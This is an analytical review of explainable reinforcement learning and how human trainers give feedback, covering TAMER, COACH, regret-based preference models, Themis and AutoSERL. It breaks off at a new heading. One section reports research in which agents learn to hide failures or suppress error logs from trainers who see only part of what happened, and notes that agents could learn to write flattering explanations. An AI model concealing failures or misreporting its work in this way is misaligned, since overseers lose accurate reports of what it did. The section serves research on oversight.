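In the *learning* phase, the domain expert becomes the trainer, and the specialists supervise. For the robot, the trainer might be a forester who gives evaluative feedback, advice, preferences or demonstrations. The forester needs to know what the robot perceives, what its current policy does and what effect the feedback has had. Retzlaff and colleagues write that if agents supply clear explanations, "human trainers can understand how agents perceive the world and provide better feedback". They cite no source for this sentence and do not explain how the feedback would improve.

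Their example suggests one way. Suppose the robot stops in front of some tall ferns. The forester sees it standing idle on good ground and presses −1. The robot may learn to keep going when it detects an obstacle, and the next obstacle may be a tree trunk. If a screen shows that the robot has classified the ferns as an obstacle, the forester can correct the classification without changing its rule about obstacles.

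For this phase, Retzlaff and colleagues recommend showing the forester the robot's view overlaid with a saliency map. When the robot is uncertain, it could slow down and highlight the problem on the screen, and the forester could then mark the ground as passable or impassable. The robot could also learn from following the forester along a safe path. Retzlaff and colleagues mention a method by Fukuchi and colleagues that describes an agent's next behaviour in the same phrases the trainer has used to instruct it. Ideally, the forester could also question or respond to an explanation, though they say such two-way explanation is still at an early stage.

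Explanations for trainers have to be fast, because the forester must react while the robot is moving, and this speed makes the explanations shallow. Retzlaff and colleagues accept this limitation because they expect the more thorough checks in development and evaluation to partly make up for it.

In *evaluation*, specialists look for glitches, and the domain expert judges whether individual decisions and whole routes make sense. Together with the project's owners, they decide whether to deploy the agent, train it further or redefine the task. They need to know what the agent has learned, which may differ from what anyone meant to teach it. For example, one image classifier learned to recognise a hospital's mark on X-rays instead of the signs of pneumonia. The proposed explanations are summaries of the policy in words, rules or code, and graphs of how it reaches decisions. Evaluators would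 also test the forestry robot in different terrain and weather, and order it to go somewhere it can't reach to see how it responds.

After *deployment*, the end-user mainly needs to know what the robot is about to do and whether it is uncertain. Retzlaff and colleagues suggest lights or sounds that signal its movements, a warning light for uncertainty, and a start-up check like the one in a car. Users should be able to switch explanations off. Delay is a serious problem because if a self-driving car's explanation arrives several seconds late, it is too late for the user to intervene.

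### Four measures of an explanation

To judge explanations, Retzlaff and colleagues adopt four measures from Milani and colleagues' *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and propose ways to quantify them.

| Measure | Meaning | Proposed test | Phases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | How truthfully the explanation represents the model | Compare the model's outputs with those the explanation predicts, or delete an input and see whether the output changes as the explanation implies | All four |
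| Performance | How well the system does its task | Time the production of the explanation | Learning, deployment |
| Relevancy | How useful the explanation is for the task and audience | Ask users | Learning, evaluation, deployment |
| Cognitive load | How much mental effort the explanation takes | Measure its size and the overlap between its parts | Evaluation, deployment |

Mean squared error is one test of fidelity. Suppose a simple set of rules predicts that the robot will turn 10° at one tree and 20° at another, and the robot turns 12° and 17°. The errors are 2 and 3, their squares are 4 and 9, and the mean is 6.5. A lower error means the rules describe the policy better. It does not measure whether the policy is good, since rules can accurately describe a policy that drives the robot into streams.

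Retzlaff and colleagues define "performance" as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* does, as the usual measure of success at the task, but then measure it by how many milliseconds an explanation takes to produce. The original meaning would be far more useful for trainers, because it could show whether an agent did better when its trainer had seen explanations. Under the tests they propose for the learning phase, a saliency map could score well by being faithful, popular and fast, even if it had no effect on the trainer's feedback.

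The test for cognitive load is also indirect. An explanation can be as small as a one-line formula, and a forester may still not understand it. Milani and colleagues themselves warn that relevancy and cognitive load are hard to measure. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends comparing people's opinions of an explanation with how well they perform when using it, such as how accurately they find a fault. It also recommends that every study include a condition with no explanation, to show whether the explanation made any difference.

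### What supports each premise

The first premise describes how people build these systems, so it doesn't need experimental support. The second premise is well supported, at least for trainers. Retzlaff and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Bareinboim in which agents that ignored human advice were more likely to learn poor policies, even though the humans could be less accurate than the agents. This result helps the argument less than it might seem to, because if flawed advice is still worth having, a trainer can be useful without understanding the agent well.

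The third premise, that understanding improves people's work, rests mostly on plausibility. In their discussion of the learning phase, the closest evidence is Habibian and colleagues' finding that people preferred questions that revealed what a robot had learned and found them easier to answer, but people may prefer a question without answering it better. Two other studies in that discussion report faster learning, but in those the trainer explained the feedback to the agent. They support richer feedback but don't show whether explanations help the trainer.

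Researchers have since begun to test the premise more directly. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes an experiment with a real robot arm that tests whether people give better corrective demonstrations after getting an explanation of what the robot's reward leaves underspecified than after only watching the robot. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) tested whether people who had given feedback to an agent in a grid world could tell if it had helped by comparing the agent's old and new policies.

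There is little evidence across the field for the fourth premise, that explanations produce understanding. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a research database. Only 253 had phrases such as "human feedback" or "user evaluation" in their titles or abstracts. The team read those and found that 128 had tested an explanation on people, which is 0.7% of the 18,254.

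The true share is probably higher, because the calculation counts the other 18,001 papers as untested and the search terms omitted "user study", a common name for such a test. Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7%. They also report an earlier review by Wells and Bednarz in which 17 of 25 papers on explainable reinforcement learning had no user testing. That sample is small, but it is specific to reinforcement learning. Many of the tests that did take place were also weak, and some only asked people whether they found a method explainable.

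Another argument for explanations is that they build trust. Retzlaff and colleagues argue that people won't use an agent they distrust. Krajna, Brcic and colleagues (2022), in *Explainability in reinforcement learning*, go further and claim that only explainability can produce the trust that cooperation needs. They support this with a citation and no experiment of their own. The claim is too strong, since people trust lifts and aircraft that they couldn't explain. More trust also doesn't guarantee better feedback, because a trainer who trusts a faulty robot may watch it less closely. Krajna and colleagues recognise part of this danger and ask for truthful explanations that account for attitudes to risk and limits on the system's own computation.

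The fifth premise has the least support. Thomaz and Breazeal improved learning by giving trainers a separate channel for guidance, without explaining the algorithm. Christiano and colleagues' raters trained agents successfully after reading a one- or two-sentence task description. Even the forestry robot, which slows down when uncertain, would direct the forester's attention to the right moment without giving any reasons. Retzlaff and colleagues' most prominent example of successful human feedback is ChatGPT, and they present explanation as a way to improve that process further, which is a weaker claim than saying that success depends on it.

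### The difficulties they concede

Retzlaff and colleagues acknowledge that existing methods have limits. The most damaging one for their argument comes from a survey by Glanois and colleagues, who warned that explanations of a network are unreliable and don't make sense until its training is complete. Before then, the network has no coherent behaviour to explain. But a trainer gives feedback while the agent is still learning. An early saliency map might highlight ferns at one moment and sky at the next, and a forester who tried to correct the robot's focus would be responding to noise.

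They leave the specialists to decide when explanations become informative. They also recommend *pre-training*, in which the agent learns some general skills before the trainer arrives, so that the trainer can compare two purposeful movements instead of two random ones. This would shorten the period in which explanations are useless, though the agent would still have to learn the forester's task starting from a policy that is still changing.

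Saliency maps have problems even with a trained agent. Retzlaff and colleagues warn that the maps can mislead people, create false trust and encourage confirmation bias. If the map highlights the ferns, the forester learns that they influenced the output but can't tell whether the robot classified them as an obstacle or used them as a landmark. Retzlaff and colleagues still recommend saliency maps for trainers because the maps are quick to produce and easy to take in.

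Many methods also fail to scale. A person can check a policy described in ten blocks of code, but a hundred blocks are very hard to check. Researchers have tried many of these methods only on toy problems. Shorter summaries face the trade-off between simplicity and accuracy that Metz and colleagues describe. Retzlaff and colleagues also agree with Puiutta and Veith that explanation methods neglect the people who use them. They add that explanation alone won't uncover every error, and advise teams to also use performance figures and the judgement of subject experts.

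### Themis and the missing tools

Testing whether explanations improve feedback in RLHF requires software that trains an agent, shows people clips with and without explanations, and feeds their choices back into training. Chouliaras, Connolly and Chatzopoulos (2026) write in *Themis* that no publicly available framework combined RLHF with explanation methods. They compare their system with five earlier ones, none of which supported explanations for the trainer.

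Their system, Themis, works with more than 200 simulated environments, including Atari games and robot simulations. It follows the loop that Christiano and colleagues introduced, with three reward models and a choice of rules for selecting clips. Themis can generate explanations of two clips before a trainer compares them. The trainer then sees the clips side by side, each above a second video that overlays a saliency map on the agent's input. Themis includes two methods that estimate how much each part of an input contributed to an output and one that traces an output back to influential training examples, and researchers can add others. A web platform distributes the clips to participants and collects their answers.

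Chouliaras and colleagues did not test the explanations on human trainers. Their training experiments on Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout used a simulated trainer that always chose the clip with the higher true score. Agents trained on these choices performed about as well as agents trained on the true score, and sometimes better. To test the web platform, the team used up to 1,000 scripted bots that logged in, watched videos and submitted answers. The median response time at peak load stayed below a tenth of a second.

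The team reports that turning on the explanations did not change the results and only made the experiments longer. This is not evidence against explanations, because the simulated trainer in the published algorithm receives only the two clips, so an explanation could not have affected its choice.

Real trainers also behave differently from simulated ones. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), eight people rated an agent's behaviour and often gave different ratings to attempts with similar returns, which a simulated trainer would have rated alike. The agents trained on human ratings did only slightly worse, but some of the variation in the ratings may come from misunderstandings that an explanation could remove.

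Themis makes such an experiment easier to run. Its built-in saliency maps don't explain the reward model, but researchers can plug in methods that examine it. Chouliaras and colleagues say the reward model deserves more explanation.

### Whether training could need people less

If it is so hard to explain an agent to its trainer, it may be better to rely less on the trainer. For language models, AI judges and automatic checks of results already do some of the work of human raters. A program that checks arithmetic answers, for example, avoids the errors that raters make when they are tired or misunderstand the agent.

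In robotics, the strongest argument for removing the person is that operators who supervise a robot get tired, respond at uneven speeds and cost money for every hour of training. In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied when operators had to step in during training with an earlier system, HIL-SERL, and wrote rules to step in for them. Their system, AutoSERL, needs one demonstration.

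As the robot works, AutoSERL moves a window along the demonstrated path. If the robot's hand is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the window, and that point is not behind it, the system steers the hand to within 5 mm of the point. If the hand gets stuck near the object for 20 steps, the system moves it back to a safe position and replays part of the demonstration. In the main experiments, all this guidance stopped permanently once the robot completed an attempt with fewer than ten interventions.

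AutoSERL learned six tasks, including inserting a plug and opening a drawer, and succeeded in all 50 test attempts at each. On five of the six, it reached that success rate at least as fast as HIL-SERL, which had a live operator and 20 demonstrations. It learned to hang a spoon on a hook in 35 minutes, compared with 70 for HIL-SERL. In one test, the robot needed 54 steps for a task that had taken 99 in the demonstration. These comparisons used fixed starting positions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a single demonstration is not enough for tasks that can go wrong in many ways.

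For tasks like these, AutoSERL undermines the case for explaining the agent to a live trainer, because it doesn't use one. People still gave the demonstration, marked two recovery points on it, defined success, and provided the reward by manually labeling success or failure. For the spoon, success meant that the hole in the handle touched the curved part of the hook, so a spoon could meet the definition and still fall when the robot let go.

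Defenders of Retzlaff and colleagues can reply that automation moves human judgement to other phases without removing it. The other replacements also depend on human judgement, because someone has to tell an AI judge what to value, check its verdicts, and write the program that tests an answer. With no trainer watching, the agent may learn to exploit any mistakes these people make.

This reply successfully defends the first premise, but it doesn't show that the people who remain need explanations. Anyone can see whether a plug is in its socket, so an evaluator can learn most of what they need to know about that task under those conditions from 50 test attempts. The forestry robot is harder to evaluate because it will encounter ground, weather and people that no set of trials has covered. An evaluator who knows only how often it succeeded has little basis for predicting what it will do there.

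## What formal models show about misunderstood feedback

Formal models can show what goes wrong when a trainer misunderstands an agent in a particular way. Researchers assume a certain kind of trainer and a certain learning algorithm, then calculate what the agent would learn. The calculation can show how serious the mistake would be and whether it would be better to explain something to the trainer or to correct what the algorithm assumes about people, but it can't show how often real people make the mistake.

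### Praise treated as reward

In a simple example, a robot is in a corridor, three steps from a door that ends the task. The trainer presses +1 for each step forward and nothing, which counts as 0, for each step back. An engineer uses this feedback as the reward for an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm with a discount factor γ of 0.9.

If the robot walks straight to the door, it earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If it steps forward and back forever, it earns 1 for the first move, nothing for the second, 0.81 for the third, nothing for the fourth, and so on, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.81), or about 5.26. A good algorithm will therefore teach the robot to pace back and forth, even though every press was a correct judgement of the step before it. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) calls such loops positive reward cycles and says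 that earlier research often found them when algorithms treated feedback as reward.

A trainer who knew how the algorithm worked could prevent the loop by pressing −1 for each step back, which cuts the return from pacing to 0.53. A milder penalty might fail. When the robot is one step from the door, going through it earns 1. Stepping back first, at a penalty of p, and then forward and through the door earns −p + 0.9 + 0.81, which is more than 1 if p is below 0.71. With γ at 0.99, the threshold rises to 0.97. In a corridor, the trainer could punish a step back as heavily as they praise a step forward. In a building with many rooms, they would have to make sure that no round trip earned a net reward. They would then be designing a reward function, which human feedback was supposed to make unnecessary.

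All of this assumes the trainer never changes how they respond. A real person who saw the robot pacing would probably stop praising it, but then the robot would also get 0 for steps that do lead to the door.

### TAMER and future praise

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, removed the loop by changing what the algorithm does with the presses. Their framework, TAMER, builds a model of the trainer, written Ĥ, that predicts how much praise each action would get in each state. The agent then repeats four steps:

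1. It collects any feedback the trainer has given since its last action.
2. If there is some, it compares the feedback with what Ĥ predicted and adjusts Ĥ to reduce the error.
3. It uses Ĥ to predict the feedback for every action available now.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

In the corridor, Ĥ, the robot's prediction of the trainer's feedback, soon reaches about 1 for a step forward and stays at 0 for a step back, so the robot walks to the door. The robot never adds up the praise it could collect later. The trainer's scale doesn't matter, because the robot just picks the action with the highest predicted praise. If the trainer presses nothing, Ĥ doesn't change, since the trainer may have looked away or left.

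Knox and Stone justify having the TAMER agent ignore the future by assuming that an attentive trainer has already considered the long-term effects of each action. The trainer therefore has to look ahead instead of the agent. Suppose the door is locked and the key lies two tiles behind the robot. A trainer who knows this can praise the steps back towards the key, but one who doesn't will teach the robot to stand at the locked door. Explaining TAMER to the second trainer would not help, because they lack knowledge of the task.

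TAMER also relies on the trainer to make the robot try new things. If the trainer keeps punishing an unwanted action, the reward TAMER predicts for it eventually drops below that of some other action, and the robot switches. Knox and Stone found this sufficient in their own tasks but point out that it fails for good actions the trainer doesn't know about.

### COACH and a moving standard

Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues later found in an experiment that people judge the same action differently depending on how the agent has behaved before. They designed COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) for such trainers. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH uses the trainer's feedback in place of the critic's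 estimate.

COACH treats feedback as an estimate of the action's advantage over the current policy. Suppose a robot can bump into a wall, step sideways or step forward, and these actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. If the robot nearly always bumps into the wall, the state is worth about 1, so a sideways step has an advantage of about +1 and deserves praise. Once the robot nearly always steps forward, the state is worth about 3, and the same sideways step has an advantage of about −1. Meanwhile, the advantage of stepping forward falls from about 2 to about 0, so COACH's model fits a trainer who stops praising the robot for something it has already learned.

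After each action a in state s, COACH changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, according to the feedback f:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \, f \, \frac{\nabla_\theta \pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the action, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises this probability, and α sets the size of the change. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. Dividing by π(a|s) makes adjustments larger for rare actions, which compensates for how seldom the robot tries them. In the corridor, each +1 makes stepping forward more likely, but the robot is not maximizing total praise, so it has no incentive to pace.

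MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the learner's policy converges to a local optimum if the feedback matches either the action's value or its advantage under the current policy. No small change would improve a locally optimal policy, but a very different policy might be better. They acknowledge that the trainer would have to see the learner's policy to give such feedback exactly. In practice, the trainer has to guess the policy from what the robot does.

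Feedback that suits COACH can make a TAMER agent behave worse. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a robot to stay still whenever it saw a ball and to move forward if it saw only a cylinder. They praised it many times in quick succession for staying by the ball, then taught it to approach the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once, it moved forward. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that after the repeated praise Ĥ predicts 5 for staying and 4 for moving forward. A single +1 is far below 5, so TAMER lowers its prediction for staying, perhaps to 3, and moving forward now has the higher number. With COACH, any positive feedback makes staying more likely.

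The opposite mistake should do less harm. If a trainer always scores the three actions 1, 2 and 3, regardless of the robot's current behaviour, COACH's average update still favours the action that scores 3, although praising every action may slow learning.

In the same trials, a TurtleBot robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER it learned only those taught directly, and failed at those built from simpler ones. The trainer was one of COACH's designers and used techniques that suit it, so the comparison is weak evidence of how other trainers would do. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended COACH to neural networks that learn from raw pixels in Minecraft.

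Both algorithms also allow for slow reactions, without the trainer having to know about it. People usually respond 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they mean to judge, while the TurtleBot chose an action every 33 milliseconds. TAMER spread each press over the actions in that window, and COACH attached it to the action six steps earlier and gave some credit to older ones.

So engineers can remove the corridor loop without teaching the trainer anything, which counts against the idea that explanation is the only remedy. Explanation could still help with the remaining problems. A TAMER trainer would benefit from being told to keep praising good behaviour after the robot has mastered it. A COACH trainer would benefit from seeing how likely the robot is to take each action. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest studying how people's understanding of a policy differs from the actual policy.

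### Two clips with the same cost

An algorithm can misread comparisons as well as presses, though comparisons seem safer. The usual Bradley–Terry formula assumes that trainers compare the total reward within each clip. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) call this total the *partial return* and argue that people compare something else.

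Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 for each step, there is no discounting, and the robot starts five steps from its goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so a trainer who compared only those totals would have no preference. Most people would choose the clip in which the robot approaches the goal.

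*Regret* captures this difference. It measures how much worse a clip is than the best the agent could have done from the same start. If V* is the value of a state under the best possible policy, and chance plays no part, then

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \left(\text{partial return} + V^*(\text{end})\right)$$

The starting tile has a value of −5, because the best route costs 5. After two steps towards the goal, the value is −3, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. After two steps away from the goal, the value is −7, so the regret is −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. The regret-based model uses the Bradley–Terry formula with negative regret in place of total reward. A gap of 4 gives 1 / (1 + e⁻⁴), so a regret-based trainer picks the clip that approaches the goal 98% of the time.

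The two models sometimes predict opposite preferences. In another example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall but ends before it hits, while the other shows a car escaping a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the scrape has incurred a penalty so far. It also has the higher regret, so a regret-based trainer tends to choose the second clip.

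When chance affects the result, the regret of each step is the expected value of the best action minus the expected value of the action taken. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor decision even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return would include the prize.

Knox and colleagues then compared what a system could learn if people followed each model perfectly and answered every possible comparison any number of times. Answers based on regret always identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, but answers based on partial return may not. For example, adding 2 to every reward for the robot that loses 1 per step means it gains 1 per step instead. The totals of two equally long clips rise by the same amount, so the predicted choices stay the same. But the best policy under the new rewards is to avoid the goal forever, because reaching it would end the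 rewards. The problem disappears if every attempt lasts the same number of steps, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why researchers so often fix the length.

Perfectly consistent answers can also omit how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a gamble has an even chance of winning 11 or losing 10. The gamble is better, since it earns 0.5 on average. If the prize is 9, it loses 0.5 on average. A trainer who never errs and compares only outcomes will rank a win above safety and safety above a loss in both cases, so nobody can tell from the answers which policy is better. If the trainer sometimes errs, the frequency of each choice indicates how large the differences are. A regret-based trainer doesn't have to err for the answers to identify the better policy, because with a prize of 11 they prefer the gamble to the safe action even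 when the gamble loses.

If people answer by regret and the system assumes partial return, it can fit their answers and still go wrong. The two formulas are similar, but one adds up rewards and the other adds up optimal advantages, so the system mistakes advantages for rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the consequences of this error. In a corridor where each step has a reward of −1, a step forward has an advantage of 0 and a step back has an advantage of −2, because it uses a step and makes the remaining route one step longer. Comparisons don't determine the overall level of the rewards, so the fitted values might instead be 1.5 and −0.5. A step forward and a step back then add up to 1, and the system can again gain reward by pacing back and forth. A system that takes the action with the highest value, as TAMER does, goes forward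 in both cases.

The regret-based model makes its own assumptions, namely that trainers can recognise the best behaviour when they see it, that they judge decisions and not luck, and that their mistakes follow the same pattern as in the Bradley–Terry formula. Knox and colleagues expect the first assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise. When they fitted both models to 1,812 choices by 50 people, the regret-based model assigned an average probability of about 57% to the choices people made, against 54% for partial return and 50% for a coin toss (geometric averages, calculated from the reported penalties). Both models produced good policies with enough data, but the regret-based model needed fewer answers. It describes these people's choices better, though most of their behaviour remains unexplained.

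A developer could respond by using the regret-based model, which doesn't require trainers to change. But this takes more computing time, because the system has to re-estimate the best possible policy whenever its estimate of the reward changes. Alternatively, a developer could influence trainers to answer as the algorithm assumes they will, as in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025).

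Whether it is wise to explain the system to trainers depends on the algorithm. If trainers learned that the system counts only the reward within a clip, and judged clips that way, they would call the two clips of the robot a tie. Their feedback would then contain less information than before, even though they understood the system perfectly. It would make more sense to explain regret to trainers and use a system designed for judgments based on regret. Neither approach helps if the trainer can't tell a good route from a bad one.

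The choice may matter less for chatbots. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* cites a 2024 result that the predominant method of fine-tuning language models follows from either assumption.

### Outcomes the trainer cannot see

The trainers in Knox and colleagues' work see everything in a clip. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies trainers who see only part of it, like a chatbot user who reads an answer but not the web pages the chatbot consulted.

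If trainers see everything and their errors follow the Bradley–Terry pattern, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every attempt up to a constant, a result Lang and colleagues take from Skalse and colleagues. This doesn't contradict the problem of the robot that avoids its goal, because here the trainer compares whole attempts of the same fixed length, so adding a constant can't change which policy is best.

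With a partial view, the trainer has to imagine the rest. Write s for what really happened in an attempt, o for what the trainer saw of it, and B(s′ | o) for the probability the trainer gives to each history s′ that could lie behind it. The trainer then judges the attempt by its expected return:

$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o)\, G(s')$$

where G is the true return. Standard RLHF doesn't allow for this, so it fits G_obs and trains the policy to do well by that measure.

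In an invented example, a robot's task succeeds 60% of the time, and success is worth 1. The robot can hide the outcome, and a trainer who can't see it assumes an 80% chance that the task succeeded.

| The robot's habit | Average score from the trainer | True average |
|---|---|---|
| Show every outcome | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hide every outcome | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Show successes and hide failures | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.92 | 0.6 |

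The trainer gives the robot 0.8 for hiding every outcome and 0.6 for hiding none, and hiding only the failures scores higher than both. Even if hiding wastes time and lowers the score by 0.1, the trainer still gives hiding everything 0.7, while the true average falls to 0.5.

Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The agent's policy looks better to the trainer than the truly best policy because it leads the trainer to overestimate more. The definition doesn't require intent. A suspicious trainer causes the opposite problem, *overjustification*. Suppose a robot succeeds 60% of the time, but the trainer assumes 40% when outcomes are hidden, and showing them lowers the score by 0.1. The trainer then scores the robot 0.5 if it shows outcomes and 0.4 if it doesn't, so training favours showing them, although the robot would really achieve 0.6 without doing so.

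Their main theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited and that the same events always look the same to the trainer. Under these assumptions, any policy that standard RLHF rates as best but that is not truly best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to a truly best policy that RLHF doesn't rate as best. The theorem also covers methods that train a policy directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

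Lang and colleagues give the example of a software assistant that installs two packages, and can suppress error messages, while the trainer reads a log. If the log doesn't mention the second package, the trainer must decide whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure. If the trainer isn't suspicious enough, hiding errors becomes the best-rated policy. In tests with a simulated trainer, the assistant switched from hiding errors to ordinary logging at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

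Telling the trainer how often the task succeeds does not remove the advantage of hiding failures. In the invented example, a trainer who knew the true figure of 60% would give hidden outcomes 0.6, so a robot that hid everything would gain nothing. But a robot that hid only failures would still score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.84. The trainer also has to know when the robot hides things. If they knew that it hid every failure and nothing else, they would score a hidden outcome as 0, and the advantage would vanish. Lang and colleagues show that, in general, a trainer who knew the agent's exact policy and how the environment works, and who reasoned perfectly, would on average judge the policy correctly. They call this case unrealistic. The policy also changes during training, so the trainer would have to keep updating their knowledge of it.

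A developer might instead tell the system what the trainer believes. Lang and colleagues tested this approach with a simulated trainer in four cases where standard RLHF had failed, and the approach produced the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because the feedback in that case did not determine the right answer.

This *ambiguity* is the deeper limit, because the trainer can't tell a hidden success from a hidden failure. Their choices therefore reveal only an average of the two values, weighted by how likely they think each outcome is. If they believe success is 80% likely and failure 20%, a hidden success worth 1 and a hidden failure worth 0 average 0.8, but so do values of 0.5 and 2. Both pairs lead to the same answers, but an agent trained on the second would try to fail in secret. An engineer can rule this out by assuming that hiding an outcome doesn't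 change its value, but can't confirm that assumption from the feedback. Lang and colleagues prove that if no ambiguity remains, a small error in the assumed beliefs leads to only a small error in the inferred returns. If some remains, the system may infer a return function that produces worse behaviour than standard RLHF would.

When neither a better-informed trainer nor a better model of the trainer can solve the problem, the trainer needs to see more. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few fully informed judgements, which take more effort to collect, with many that take less, or letting the trainer question the agent about what happened. Questioning the agent is close to what Retzlaff and colleagues recommend, but it depends on truthful answers. Lang and colleagues' results don't cover agents that report on their own work. If the agent writes the explanations, the same training could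 teach it to write ones that please the trainer.

### What the trainer expects the agent to manage

A trainer who sees every step can still be wrong about what the agent will do next. For example, a car might have a choice between a short road along a cliff and a longer road inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly, but a car that sometimes swerves should go inland, even if the trainer watches a clip in which it happens to drive the cliff road safely.

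*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a preference model based on what the trainer believes the agent will do. The earlier regret-based model assumes that trainers rate each action as if the agent will behave perfectly afterwards. The belief-based model replaces that perfect policy with the policy the trainer expects the agent to have. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a choice between a move that earns 1 and a move that loses 1. If the agent will choose badly 30% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the trainer should prefer it. At 60%, it is worth −0.2. A trainer who expects 30% when the true figure is 60% will teach the agent to take the risky action, even though it loses more often than it wins.

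Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one under which trainers' answers produce the best policy possible from a given set of comparisons. They use it as a theoretical reference point and don't propose calculating it. Trainers should assume perfect behaviour if their answers are unlimited and free of errors and the agent can carry out any policy. Otherwise, they may do better to allow for the agent's limits.

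Dandekar and colleagues prove that if the trainer's estimate of one action's value is wrong by δ, the trained agent's expected return falls by at most δ / (1 − γ). An error of 0.1 can reduce the return by up to 1 when γ is 0.9, and by up to 10 when γ is 0.99. These figures assume the agent spends all its time in the state where the trainer is wrong. If it spends 5% of its discounted time there, the limit when γ is 0.9 drops to 0.05. An error too small to change the preferred action doesn't reduce the return. The proof requires single-step clips, error-free answers, and a policy that stores a separate choice for each state and follows every preference. A neural network doesn't fit these conditions, because learning about one state can change its behaviour in others.

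Dandekar and colleagues tested less idealized conditions by training an agent in a 7 × 7 grid with cliffs. The agent had a fixed probability of making a random move instead of the one it had chosen. A simulated trainer compared 100 recorded attempts, assuming a probability of random moves that could differ from the true one. The table shows the average returns after training.

| Trainer assumes | Agent never moves randomly | 10% random | 30% random | 50% random |
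|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% random | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% random | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% random | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% random | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the correct belief produced the highest return. When the agent moved randomly 10% of the time, however, a trainer who wrongly assumed it was perfect got 3.11, compared with 1.47 for one who was right. At 30%, the correct belief did only slightly better than assuming perfection, and the margins of error overlap. Underestimating a perfect agent made a much larger difference, lowering the return by 4 to 6 points. In this grid, a trainer who knew nothing about the agent would lose little by assuming it was perfect. That weakens the practical case for correcting trainers' beliefs, though one small grid isn't enough to decide the matter for real cars near cliffs.

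Dandekar and colleagues still recommend improving trainers' understanding of the agent. In their study with people, a short video of a car's driving could change which clips people preferred. They advise developers to tell trainers about known limitations and to show them fresh, unselected examples of the agent's behaviour during training. If developers hid the failures, the same videos would manipulate trainers instead of informing them. This advice supports Retzlaff and colleagues' view that trainers need to know what the agent's current policy does, but trainers may be able to learn this by watching the agent, without any account of how its network works.

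Showing trainers the current policy can mislead them. The ideal belief concerns the agent as it will be after training, and a half-trained car may swerve far more than the finished one. Trainers who watch a video of it could teach it to go inland permanently. The same video would suit a COACH trainer, because COACH needs feedback relative to the current policy. A trainer using the regret-based model should disregard the video and compare the car with a perfect driver. What trainers need to understand about the agent therefore depends on the algorithm, and an interface that shows the agent's behaviour should also tell them which standard to judge it by.

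The system could also try to infer what the trainer believes. Gong and Zhang, whose work Dandekar and colleagues cite, proposed a way to infer a person's goals together with their mistaken beliefs about how the environment works. Choices alone may not be enough to tell goals from beliefs. Suppose the cliff road saves time worth 1, and a trainer prefers the inland road. The trainer may value a crash at −10 and think it has a 20% chance, which makes the cliff road worth 1 − 2 = −1. Or they may value a crash at −40 and think it has a 5% chance, which also gives −1. The two trainers would make the same choice equally often. If the true chance is 5%, the car should take the cliff road for the first trainer, for whom it is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and the inland road for the second. Lang and colleagues cite a general result by Mindermann and Armstrong that a system can't learn both a person's values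 and the way they choose without further assumptions. Here the developer could ask the trainer how likely they think a crash is.

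## Experiments on what trainers see and are told

Experiments with people can test formal models' assumptions about trainers and whether an agent learns more when its trainers see or know more. The conclusions depend heavily on what the experimenters measure, because an interface may make people's answers more accurate or improve the agent, or it may only make people feel better informed.

### What people do with a reward button

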